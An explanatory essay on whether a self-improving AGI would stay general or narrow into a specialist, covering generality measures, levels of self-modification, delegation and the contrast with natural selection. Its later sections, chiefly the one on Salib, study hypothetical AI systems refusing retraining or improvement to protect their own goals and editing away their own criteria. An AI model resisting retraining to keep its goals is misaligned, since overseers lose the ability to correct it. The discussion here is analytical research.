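# Whether a self-improving AGI stays general, and how self-redesign differs from natural selection

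## What it means for a self-modifying system to stay general

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can handle roughly the range of intellectual tasks that a person can. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so an AGI could in principle work on its own design. The statistician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a sufficiently capable machine would design better machines than any human could. His argument leaves open whether redesign might make the machine better at everything or only extremely good at the few things it happened to work on first. Biological evolution is the obvious comparison, because natural selection has produced both narrow specialists such as the koala and broad generalists such as the rat without a designer.

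A member of the AGI mailing list who signed as Philip asked how likely it was that a self-improving AGI would remain general, and would not quickly turn itself into a "super-intelligent specialist" pursuing whichever goals caught its attention early in life. Philip thought that most people drift towards specialism as they develop, and wondered whether designers would have to build in a set of goals, perhaps including curiosity and prudence, to keep the machine wanting to stay general. The thread uses ASI to mean "artificial specialist intelligence", but the abbreviation now usually means artificial superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses it for superhuman ability across virtually all tasks and explicitly excludes systems like AlphaGo that are superhuman in a single domain.

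In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University and a journal editor in the field, replied that the answer depends on what one means by intelligence. He accepted that a self-improving system's behaviour "will inevitably become specialized", because its initial goals guide it and its available knowledge restricts it, which is what he takes adaptation to be. But he held that the system's ability to adapt stays general. If intelligence is defined by what a system can do, then on his account an AGI should gradually, though never completely, become a specialist. Wang defines it by what a system can learn, so he expects an AGI to remain general even after its behaviour has narrowed. He compared it to a human baby, which has the potential to work in a great many domains but cannot realise that potential in all of them.

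Wang's answer involves two properties, which we can call *generality of behaviour* and *generality of learning*. The first is the range of tasks a system can do well now, and the second is the range it could learn to do well with experience. A newborn has almost no generality of behaviour but a great deal of generality of learning, while a 1990s chess program has very little of either. Practice changes what an ordinary learner can do but mostly leaves its capacity to learn unchanged. If a system can rewrite its own learning procedure, that capacity is no longer guaranteed to stay the same, and much of the argument over Philip's question depends on this difference.

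### Measuring generality

The best-known formal measure comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They start from an informal idea, that intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), taken over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action given everything the agent has seen. An environment μ takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, and the rewards define the goal. The set E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward π can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment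 with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because nobody can average evenly over infinitely many environments, and they favour simple ones to reward agents for applying Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

Their example of a specialist is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Its V for chess is very high, but chess is complex enough to carry a small weight. Its V is low everywhere else because it can only play chess, so its Υ is very low. They point out that if someone changed the rules, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers modified it.

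Υ mostly captures generality of learning, because V adds up reward over the agent's whole life. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle and another that spends 80 cycles exploring at an average of 0.2 before settling at 1.0. (This example comes before they cap total reward at 1.) After 100 cycles the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36, but by cycle 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Comparing them at cycle 50 would therefore favor the agent that earns less in the long run. Genewein and colleagues make a related point about AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on this measure. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training procedure together, not with a trained model.

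Υ is close to useless as a practical test because no program can compute K exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The measure also depends on the choice of reference machine, roughly the programming language, because that choice affects the length of the shortest program. In a language that encoded the rules of chess in three bits, for example, Deep Blue would score fairly high. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the measure is unbiased only under a constraint on that choice. Legg and Hutter reply that switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, which should be small for any reasonable machine. That is true, but even a 20-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of about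 a million.

The more awkward feature for Philip's question is that Υ is a single number. An agent could raise it by getting much better in some environments while getting worse in others, and the total would not show the losses. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) measure capability and generality separately in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They plot an agent's average performance ψ(h), between 0 and 1, against task difficulty h. *Capability* Ψ is the area under that curve. *Generality* is 1/S, where S = √(2M − Ψ²) is the spread of the curve and M is the integral of h × ψ(h), which grows when the agent's successes lie among harder tasks. An agent that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it has zero spread and therefore infinite generality, even if the cut-off is so low that the agent is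 quite weak.

Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks of rising difficulty, where task 1 covers difficulties from 0 to 1, task 2 covers 1 to 2, and so on up to 10. An even agent scores 0.5 on every task. An uneven agent scores 1 on five tasks and 0 on the other five. Both average 0.5 and have a capability of 5. The uneven agent's generality depends entirely on which five tasks it solves, so the even agent is not necessarily more general.

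| Agent | Average score | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even: 0.5 on every task | 0.5 | 5 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| Uneven: solves tasks 1 to 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Uneven: solves tasks 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Uneven: solves tasks 6 to 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

Suppose a system starts out solving tasks 1 to 5, rewrites itself, and ends up solving the odd-numbered tasks, which might be all the tasks about programming. Its average score and its capability are unchanged, but it has gained some hard tasks and lost easy ones in a subject where it now solves nothing. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that an agent's consistent scores across tasks can hide a weakness, using two agents that both average 0.625. When they regroup the items by subject, the agent with the steadier scores across six tasks fails every item in one subject.

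In real test results, the correlation between capability and a normalised version of generality was 0.03 among 496 people solving maze puzzles and 0.36 among 48 people completing letter series. More capable people were therefore no narrower than others on the mazes, and somewhat broader on the letter series. Two computer programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well on the letter series but had lower generality than most of the humans, because they solved some hard series that suited them and missed easy ones of other kinds. However, these results compare individuals at one moment and do not track one system as it changes.

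How general a self-modifying AI appears on this measure depends on the difficulty scale. A task that is easy for people may be hard for a machine, so the same system could come out general on one scale and patchy on another. The experiments also measured only skills that the subjects already had. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that the formulas would work equally well for "potential" general intelligence, the capacity to acquire new skills, but testing that requires controlled conditions in which the subject learns something. Generality of learning is much harder to measure than generality of behaviour, which is one reason most of the available data concern behaviour.

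### What a system can change

Self-modification is any lasting change that a system makes to its own code, architecture, weights or learning procedure. Requiring the change to last excludes much of what people loosely call self-improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that update a deployed model's state from methods that spend extra computation on the problem at hand, for instance by sampling many answers and taking the most common one. The extra computation typically leaves the system unchanged after the run, but it can lead to a lasting change if the system then trains itself on the answers it found.

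A system built around a language model has several parts that could be changed. The outermost is the *scaffold*, the program that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and workflow. It is ordinary text and code, so it is the easiest part to edit and restore. Next are the *weights*, the numbers that training sets. Some of the methods that Niu and colleagues survey adjust only a small add-on module called an adapter, and others update every weight. Further in, the *architecture* determines how the weights fit together, and so which functions the network could compute with any choice of weights. The *learning rule* determines how experience alters the weights. A system may also be able to rewrite the procedure that proposes changes to all these parts and decides which to keep.

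The depth of the edit matters for Philip's question. A careless change to a prompt can remove a skill, but restoring the old prompt brings it back. Retraining can overwrite abilities, which is harder to reverse without a saved copy. A change to the architecture or the learning rule can alter what the system can learn afterwards, and Wang's reassurance depends on that part of the system.

Whether a change counts as an improvement is a further matter. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorts self-improving software into three levels:

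- Modification changes the code without making it any better. Computer viruses that rewrite themselves to escape detection are the standard example. (Yampolskiy reserves the term "self-modification" for this level, a narrower use than the one above, which covers all three.)
- Improvement tunes the software towards a fixed and well-understood objective, as genetic algorithms do. Returns diminish quickly once the easy gains have gone.
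- Recursive improvement makes the system better at improving itself, so that each version is better at producing the next. It can replace the original algorithm with a completely different one, and do so repeatedly.

Under this scheme, inventing a faster kind of memory would count as recursive improvement, but buying more memory does not. Yampolskiy also describes how a process that looks recursive can stop producing improvements. A program that speeds up other programs, applied to its own source code, might gain 20 per cent on the first pass and 3 per cent on the second, then reach a point where further passes gain nothing.

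At the middle level, improvement is harder to define for a general system than for a specialized one. Software with one job gets better by becoming faster or more accurate. In general-purpose software, Yampolskiy observes, a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to claim that the new version is an improvement at all. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that forecasts of an "intelligence explosion" also assume that versions can be compared this way, since an exponential curve of intelligence against time makes sense only if intelligences can be ranked in a single order from less to more. If they cannot, somebody, or some part of the system, has to choose which tasks count when deciding whether to keep a change. A narrow choice could produce the specialist that Philip had in mind.

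The meaning of "self" is also in question. After enough rounds of recursive improvement, most of the original code may be gone, and Yampolskiy suggests thinking of the system as building a different system that pursues the same goals better. On this view, a line of successive systems stays general or narrows, much as a lineage does in biology.

Rewriting code is only one way for that line to advance. Genewein and colleagues describe three routes to recursive improvement and match each to a way human abilities grew. The genetic route changes the design itself, including the code, the training methods and the hardware. Human genes evolve slowly, whereas an AI can make quick, fine-grained changes to its own design. The memetic route, which corresponds to human culture, works through reusable data. An AI produces proofs, tools, notes or worked solutions that save effort later or help train its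 successor. AlphaZero reached superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go this way, learning from its own games while its design stayed fixed.

The cooperative route is division of labour. Specialised agents work more efficiently, and the group reinvests the resources it saves in more agents and further specialisation. In the report's example, Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food. This route complicates Philip's question, because every agent could become narrower while the group became more general, and the answer would then depend on which of the two the question was about. Genewein and colleagues think the effect is weak at present. Specialisation among today's AI agents is often superficial, with copies of one generalist model given different instructions, and the gains often come from working in parallel.

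### Natural selection and the evidence available

Natural selection requires three conditions. Members of a population must differ from one another (variation), offspring must tend to inherit those differences (heredity), and some variants must leave more descendants than others because of them (differential reproduction). For example, if a few bacteria in a flask carry a mutation that lets them pump out an antibiotic, then when a little of the drug is added, they divide more often than their neighbours and pass the mutation on. Before long, most of the bacteria in the flask are their descendants, though no single bacterium has improved or planned anything. Biologists use "fitness" for the rate at which a variant is copied into the next generation. None of the three conditions requires DNA, so AI systems can meet them too: developers try out many variants, build new systems from old ones,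 and give more computing power to the lines they prefer. An AI's fitness then amounts to the resources its descendants receive. The conditions don't require intelligence or generality either. As Legg and Hutter remark, a test that counted offspring might rank bacteria as the most intelligent life on Earth. Deliberate redesign differs from natural selection because a designer can look ahead and choose a variation before trying it out.

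Nobody has observed a fully autonomous AGI redesigning itself by any of these routes. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that improved itself recursively. In 2026 Genewein and colleagues wrote that weak loops of recursive improvement, still involving people, were arguably already running through automated searches for better network designs, AI-assisted chip design and AI help with research code. They added that the dynamics remain poorly understood and that the process might fizzle out. Yampolskiy would class a loop that includes human engineers as indirect recursive improvement, because the engineers themselves do not get smarter.

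The evidence on Philip's question is all indirect, and each kind has a different limitation. Conceptual arguments address the full case but rest on assumptions about what such a system would want and how well it could foresee the results of its edits. Theorems about learning are certain given their premises, but a real system may not satisfy those premises. Mathematical models of evolution, and experiments on microbes and self-copying computer programs, show when populations narrow or broaden over many generations, but no organism in them designs its own offspring. Experiments on AI systems that rewrite their scaffolds or retrain their weights are closer in mechanism to self-redesign, but people choose the tasks and usually set the test that determines which changes are kept. AI companies that use their models to build the next ones work at the largest scale, but human researchers make many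 of the decisions.

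## Arguments that a self-improver would stay general or become a specialist

### Early goals and scarce resources

The simplest argument that a self-improver would become a specialist assumes that it keeps whichever changes help most with its current goals. Those goals rely on some abilities more than others, so it improves those abilities first. It may then find it easier to continue in the same field than to start in a new one. After many rounds, the goals it happened to start with would determine what it is good at.

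How far a self-improver would specialize depends on how quickly the returns fall as it devotes more computing to a subject. Suppose a system has 100 units of computing to divide between programming and medicine, and its skill in each is the square root of the units it devotes to it. If its goals give both skills equal weight, it does best to devote 50 units to each, for a skill of about 7.1 in both. If they give programming nine times as much weight, the best split is roughly 98.8 to 1.2, and its skill in medicine drops to 1.1. It keeps some computing on medicine only because the first units add so much skill. If skill grew with the square of the units instead, the system would do best to put everything into one subject, even if its goals gave both equal weight.

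Early goals don't have to be narrow, though. A system whose first job was to run a hospital would need to get better at many things. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) sorts existing systems into those that expand across many tasks and those that deepen their expertise in one field, such as coding, finance or medicine. So far, people have mostly made that choice for the systems. The example also depends on the system having to keep spending resources on a skill to retain it. A skill that took no resources to store would stop improving but would not disappear, so the argument is incomplete without a reason why keeping many skills would take substantial resources.

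Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, give several arguments for specialisation in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). Any system has finite energy, and if it spreads that energy over more and more tasks, the share for each one approaches zero. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning or optimisation method works best on every problem. Another argument is *negative transfer*, in which two tasks learned by one network compete for its capacity or pull its weights in conflicting directions, so that training on both makes it worse at one. Their example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, which was designed and trained specifically to predict protein structures. They doubt that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either job, unless it developed specialised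 parts internally.

These are good reasons to doubt that a system could do everything, but an AGI in the usual sense has to cover only the human range of tasks, which is large but finite. Those tasks also have a lot in common, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when they share an underlying structure. The history of language models suggests that it often does. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, points out that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 at many tasks and worse at few or none, and that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in the same way. However, developers also used far more computing power for each new model. With a fixed amount of computing power, a specialist could still need less of it per task.

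Instead of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues want "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to beat humans at any task humans do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it picks up new skills. They think even human intelligence is specialised: Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but he is bad at chess by the standard of computers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

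This is close to Wang's emphasis on what a system can learn. But the no-free-lunch theorem applies to learning methods, so it rules out a learner that is fast at everything as well as a system that is good at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only tasks that have "utility", a term they don't define. With the same restriction, several of the definitions of AGI that they reject as infeasible would avoid it too.

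### When the learning mechanism can change

Pei Wang's reply to Philip is based on the view that an intelligent system always works with incomplete knowledge and limited resources. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) credits him with championing this view almost alone. Such a system can't prepare for everything, so it adapts its behaviour to the goals and experience it has. Wang's reply doesn't discuss a system that can rewrite the mechanism it uses to adapt.

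*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) distinguishes three things a system can change: a local rule, such as a network weight; the mechanism that makes modifications, such as the training algorithm; and the criterion for judging modifications. Wang's claim holds as long as only local rules change. Once the system can edit its training algorithm, the result depends on the criterion it uses to keep or reject edits.

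Suppose a system learns by considering a very wide class of patterns, and typically needs 1,000 examples to find the right one. Every task it has met so far has involved a straight-line relationship, so it rewrites its learner to consider only straight lines. The new learner needs only ten examples, and it will pass any test made up of familiar tasks. But it can't learn a curved relationship from any amount of data, so the system has lost much of its generality of learning even though its behaviour has hardly changed.

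The system could recover if it had kept the old learner and could tell that the new one was failing. More generally, Wang's claim holds for any outermost procedure that never changes and can always restore a broad learner. But designers may not include such a procedure. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a system in which the procedure that generates improvements can itself be edited. Koch notes that some criterion must stay fixed during each evaluation, but the system may revise that criterion later.

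Wang could answer that a system aware of its own ignorance would be foolish to discard a broad learner. That may well be true, but whether the system stays general would then depend on its good judgement, whereas in his original reply its generality followed from what adaptation is.

### Hall's universal learner

The straight-line learner illustrates what Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, calls the argument from inductive bias. Every learner needs a built-in preference for certain patterns over others. A stronger preference makes learning faster but restricts what the system can learn, so any learner fast enough to be useful must be limited. This makes speed of learning a problematic measure of progress, because a self-improver that keeps the edits that make it learn a fixed set of tasks faster will tend to acquire a stronger bias towards those tasks.

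Hall's main question is whether there is a level of learning ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He calls this *universality*, by analogy with the universal computer, which can run any program. Apart from inductive bias, he considers two arguments against it:

- Animals learn, but only up to a clear ceiling. Chimpanzees will never build a chimp-level AI, however long they work at it. Humans may just have a higher ceiling, since we learn quickly in childhood and then settle into a fairly static understanding of the world.
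- Fifty years of attempts to build a self-improving program had failed. Programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside a predefined area, and programs with broad abilities got them from programmers. Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko came closest, and both ran out of steam.

The argument from past failures has become weaker. Hall wrote that automatic programming had "largely disappeared" as a field, but coding agents now rewrite their own programs and test the results. This removes much of the reason to treat the early failures as a permanent limit, though it doesn't establish universality.

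On the other side, Hall cites Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method of prediction that can find any regularity in a string of symbols. No computer can run it exactly, but nothing seems to prevent better and better approximations. He also argues that humans must have crossed some mental threshold, since Neanderthals had larger brains than ours, yet their technology barely changed for 100,000 years.

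Hall finds the example of science most compelling. An individual scientist has a limited memory and eventually dies, but the scientific community has no obvious upper bound on what it can learn. He also uses this example to address inductive bias. Individuals often have the wrong bias and never get the insight they need, but a community contains people with different biases, and someone eventually finds one that fits. Hall concludes that universality is possible and that science is an example of it, though the average person may fall just short.

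We can't tell from a few centuries of progress whether a learner is unlimited or just has a very high limit. The argument is more useful for understanding how a learner might avoid getting stuck. Hall worries that a single mind, even one with unlimited memory and lifespan, could become so set in its ways that it got stuck at a "local maximum", where every small change looks worse. A self-improver that keeps only its best version runs the same risk. One that keeps many versions with different biases is more like a scientific community. Niu and colleagues describe an existing program, the Darwin Gödel Machine, that does this by keeping an archive of diverse agents and developing several lines at once.

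Universality in Hall's sense also does not prevent bad edits. A system that could improve itself without limit might still pursue some short-term gain by removing the part that made unlimited improvement possible.

### Reasons to keep abilities that are not in use

An agent with long-lasting goals can't foresee every problem it will meet, so it has a practical reason to keep abilities it isn't using. Whether that reason is good enough depends on the resources needed to maintain the abilities. Suppose a skill takes 1 unit of computing a year to maintain, the agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of needing it, and needing it without having it would use up 100 units. Dropping the skill would save 1 unit a year but use up 2 on average, so the agent should keep it.

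Now suppose the agent could relearn the skill whenever the need arose, using 20 units each time. Relearning would use an average of only 0.4 units a year, less than maintaining the skill does, so the agent should drop it. Easy relearning weakens the case for broad behaviour, but it makes the ability to learn more valuable, because the agent now relies on that ability to recover any skill it has dropped. The instrumental argument therefore supports something like Wang's position. It also covers the case Wang left out, because it gives the agent a reason not to damage its own learning mechanism.

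The weakest part of this argument is the assumed 2 per cent chance of meeting a curve. An agent that has only ever seen straight lines may put that chance close to zero, and by the same calculation it should then discard the broad learner. The argument therefore works best for an agent that takes account of how much it doesn't know.

A related argument is that redesigning yourself takes many skills, including writing programs, doing mathematics, designing experiments and judging whether the results mean anything. If a self-improver turned itself into a pure chess machine, it would lose the ability to improve itself further and would stay at whatever level of chess it had reached. A system that keeps improving itself must therefore stay general enough to do the redesign work.

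A self-improver could still become a specialist in AI research, which might be superb at designing AI systems and poor at medicine or law. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on recursive self-improvement, treats as an open question whether advances in AI research will translate into broader capabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a change to one component may not even make a system better at research in general.

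### Delegation

A specialist in AI research could also build whatever it lacks. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that advanced AI is likely to develop this way. In his model, *comprehensive AI services*, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft, and one of the services is developing new services. On Drexler's account, general intelligence is the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and a system can do this by building something that provides them, without changing itself.

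The early-goals argument is much weaker if a general system can train separate models for specialised tasks. A system that needs to predict protein structures, for example, could train a model to do so and call on it when necessary, without becoming a protein specialist itself. Drexler expects these separate models to be narrow, because he argues that the harder developers optimise a system for a bounded task, the fewer resources it will use for anything else.

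He argues that broad systems tend to consist of narrower ones. Organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, so different people can learn them at the same time, and a chemical company gains nothing by merging the two jobs. Specialisation can also develop inside a single network. In one machine-translation system, a managing component sent sentence fragments to a few "experts" chosen from thousands of small networks. The experts had the same design, but during training they came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning.

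Drexler argues that narrow AI services can together cover the whole space of possible tasks, as small tiles can cover a floor. If a new task comes up that no existing service covers, a slower and more resource-intensive service trains a new model for it. Tasks that need a new approach go to full-scale AI research.

So the whole system may stay general while its parts do not, but only if the services that fill gaps stay general too. If the system that develops new services became good at building coding tools and bad at building anything else, the gaps elsewhere would stay open. With delegation, Philip's question applies to the part that develops new services. Delegation also makes that part easier to protect, because a developer that builds separate tools has less need to edit itself.

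Drexler also underestimated how much a single model could do. In 2019 he wrote that it was hard to imagine what "single-system generalization" could mean across the full range of human knowledge. Large language models have since combined translation, programming and a good deal of scientific knowledge in one system. This weakens his claim that breadth has to come from combining specialists, but not his point that a general system can build specialists without changing itself.

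### Built-in curiosity and prudence

Philip thought built-in goals such as curiosity and prudence might together produce a lasting drive to stay general, even though none of them aimed at generality. He took the idea from control theory, where a cluster of lower-level goals can give a system enough varied feedback to stay on course in an unpredictable environment.

Curiosity could help by giving the system a reason to practise unfamiliar tasks, which would counteract the pull of its early goals. Prudence could help by making it check each edit for damage before adopting it. Niu and colleagues recommend practical equivalents for self-modifying systems. One is testing on tasks kept out of the improvement process, a test the straight-line learner would have failed if it had included a few curves. They also recommend checking that old abilities still work and being able to return to an earlier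 version.

The best reply is that developers can't simply install a goal. They reward behaviour during training, and the system may learn to pursue something that happened to coincide with the reward. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests that each needed a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Training for curiosity could similarly produce a system that seeks out novelty without learning anything useful from it.

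A system that can revise its own evaluation criterion could also remove its own curiosity, particularly if curiosity was using resources that its other goals could use. But a system that cares about its present goals has a reason to protect them, since a future version without them would not pursue them. Even then, it would be protecting the goals it has, which may differ from the ones its designers intended.

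Philip's proposal seems worth trying, but the "prudence" half looks more dependable than the "curiosity" half, because developers can run outside tests on a new version whether or not the system values its own breadth.

### Whether a system would agree to redesign itself

All these arguments assume that a system able to redesign itself would do so. The usual reason is that greater capability helps with almost any goal. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that many systems would in fact refuse. People fear a more capable AI because its goals might conflict with theirs. An AI thinking about creating a more capable version of itself has the same reason for fear. (Salib notes that words like "fear" can be metaphors here for how a goal-directed system would act.)

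Salib argues that an AI couldn't simply copy its goals into a new version, using the example of an AI that people train to make paper clips. It learned by bending metal and came to value the bending. It then trains a successor with exactly the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting is quicker and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but to the original it is a dangerous rival that uses up metal without bending it. The original can't copy its real goals directly either, because they are spread over billions of weights that nobody knows how to read. Retraining itself, instead of building a separate successor, carries the same risk.

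Whether a system refuses depends on which of three abilities it acquires first: recognising this risk, improving itself, or making sure that an improved version keeps its goals. Salib thinks systems will probably acquire them in that order, because most people can understand the risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a while at around human level, at least if the AIs have any influence over it. A system that refused would not make itself more general or more specialised, though people could still do either to it.

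The most convincing reply is that many improvements pose little threat to a system's goals. The system could run on faster hardware, add a search tool, or make a small edit, test it and keep a backup. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively low-risk, but says that building it would take conspicuous physical work and that a very large increase in speed might change the system's priorities. He also warns that copies of the system could become competitors if each copy's goals refer to itself. Despite these limits, a long series of small, tested changes could still add up to a large improvement.

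If both sides are partly right, a cautious system would prefer using tools and specialist helpers to changing its own learning rule. The result would be roughly what Drexler describes, a stable general core with narrow parts around it. Less reassuringly, a system with a simple goal might find it easier to check that a new version still had that goal, so the systems most willing to redesign themselves could be the ones with the narrowest aims.

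Salib's argument covers only systems that understand their own situation and act on their own goals. Today's coding agents rewrite themselves because researchers set them to do it. Salib explicitly excludes tools of that kind, so their self-modification is not evidence against his argument.

### What an experiment could check

Most of these positions make predictions that researchers could test with three sets of tasks. Scores on the first set determine which edits the system keeps. The second set contains tasks that the system can already do but that don't affect which edits it keeps. The third contains unfamiliar tasks, which the system has to learn from a fixed amount of data. If scores on the second set fall after several rounds of self-modification, the system's behaviour has narrowed. If the system gets worse at learning the unfamiliar tasks, its learning has become less general too.

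| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Early goals steer improvement | Identical systems given different first tasks grow further apart | They end up with similar abilities |
| Breadth is expensive | Systems with less computing power lose more of their unused skills | Losses are the same at every budget |
| The learning mechanism stays general | Unfamiliar tasks remain as easy to learn as before, even when the system can edit its learning rule | They become harder to learn once the rule is editable |
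| Faster learning means stronger bias | Edits that speed up familiar learning slow down unfamiliar learning, and keeping diverse versions reduces the damage | Both kinds of learning speed up together |
| Unknown problems favour breadth | The system maintains more unused skills, or a broader learner, when future tasks are harder to predict | Unpredictability makes no difference |
| Delegation preserves the core | A system that can build separate tools edits itself less and stays broader | It narrows just as much with tools as without |
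| Built-in goals preserve generality | A system trained for curiosity stays broader than its twin, even after it can edit that goal | The advantage disappears or never appears |
| Capable systems fear self-improvement | Systems that understand the risk accept faster hardware but refuse retraining that could change their goals | They accept both equally readily |

The most direct test of Wang's claim would compare two copies of a system, only one of which could edit its learning rule. Salib's prediction is harder to test, since a model might refuse retraining simply because its developers had taught it to. Researchers would have to check whether the model became more willing to be retrained when they gave it a reliable way to confirm that its goals would survive.

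## How deliberate redesign differs from natural selection

Arguments about whether a self-improving AI would become narrower mostly concern a system that chooses its own edits, whereas in natural selection nothing chooses the changes. Both processes can build complicated systems out of simple ones, but biology is an imperfect guide to what a self-improving AI would do because the two differ in ways that affect how fast a lineage changes and whether it stays general.

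### Where new variants come from

Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful. Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic can't produce on demand the mutation that would save them, so either some happen to have it or they all die. But a programmer whose program keeps running out of memory can find the code that stores the data and rewrite it.

Computer viruses have undergone both deliberate redesign and natural selection. Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that designed organisms able to reproduce and evolve would appear within fifty to a hundred years, and discussed viruses as an early, partial example. Viruses had already evolved enough to fit into a family tree, mainly because human programmers kept rewriting them. Random changes to a virus's code almost always broke it. Living things tolerate small random changes much better, which is one reason blind variation works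 in biology.

A designer's edit is more likely to be an improvement than a random one because the designer knows something about designs that nobody has tried. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in *Surprised by Brains* (2008), a dialogue between a sceptic and a believer who have watched evolution for billions of years but have never seen an intelligent creature. The sceptic can't see how brains could beat evolution, since it takes millions of real-world trials to find out whether a mutation is any good. The believer answers that brains use abstraction, so they can learn something about other designs from the results for a few.

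A program might have a dial that runs from 1 to 1,000, and perform best when the dial is at 700. A blind process that starts at 100, moves one notch at random and keeps only improvements needs 600 successful moves to reach 700, which takes about 1,200 trials. A designer who assumes that performance follows a parabola can calculate the peak from three tests, but may jump to a bad setting if that assumption is wrong.

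One reader of the dialogue objected that the space of all possible programs has no such regularities to exploit, and another replied that programmers do well by working in a small, orderly part of it. Yudkowsky admitted that comparing AI with the arrival of brains was only a surface analogy. He used it to show that a real change can look absurd beforehand, so it makes very fast redesign easier to imagine but doesn't show that such redesign is likely.

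### Large steps and unfinished parts

Most genetic changes are small. A single mutation can occasionally give an animal an extra limb, and a cell sometimes duplicates a whole chromosome, but in *The Selfish Machine?* the philosophers Boudry and Friederich treat such large jumps as exceptions. Engineers who understand how a machine works can change much more of it at once and still expect it to run. An aircraft company can replace a piston engine with a jet, and an AI company can drop one architecture and train a model with a completely different one.

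Natural selection also has to work with parts that are useful straight away. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, imagines an eye that needs five genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. If 20 per cent of the population has each gene, independently of the others, only 1 individual in 3,125 (0.2⁵) has a complete eye. Selection has little chance to favour a combination that rare. If four of the genes are already universal, however, 1 individual in 5 has a complete eye and the last gene can spread. Each part therefore has to become common for some benefit of its own before other parts can depend on it. A designer can build a part that is useless on its own and add the parts it needs later.

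A system that edits the code it is running on has less freedom than engineers working on a separate machine. The engineers can leave the machine in pieces for weeks, but the system has to keep working well enough to make the next edit. It can avoid this constraint by building the new version as a separate copy, which is also a safer way to make any large change.

Evolution could not aim at general intelligence, so our ancestors first accumulated complex but non-general machinery, each piece useful for some other reason. Designers can plan for generality from the beginning, so Yudkowsky expected a successful AI to start out general but primitive and then become more complex. Language models fit about half of this forecast. The early ones were weak at a wide range of tasks and later ones became good at them, but their breadth came from training on an enormous variety of text. Nobody designed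 a set of subsystems to fit together the way Yudkowsky had in mind.

### Inheriting what a parent has learned

An AI can copy what it has learned directly into its successors as weights or code, whereas a chess player's children have to learn the game from the beginning. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who proposed a version of it before Darwin. Farmer and Belin expected this kind of inheritance to make artificial organisms evolve extremely quickly. Lo and Zhao's mathematical model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) leads to a similar conclusion when learning is effective enough.

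AI lineages can also mix, because companies copy their competitors' ideas. This makes the family tree of AI systems more tangled than that of most animals. Bacteria similarly take up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria, but an AI might go further and search for what it needs. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that a language model could predict which function it lacks, then find code that supplies it.

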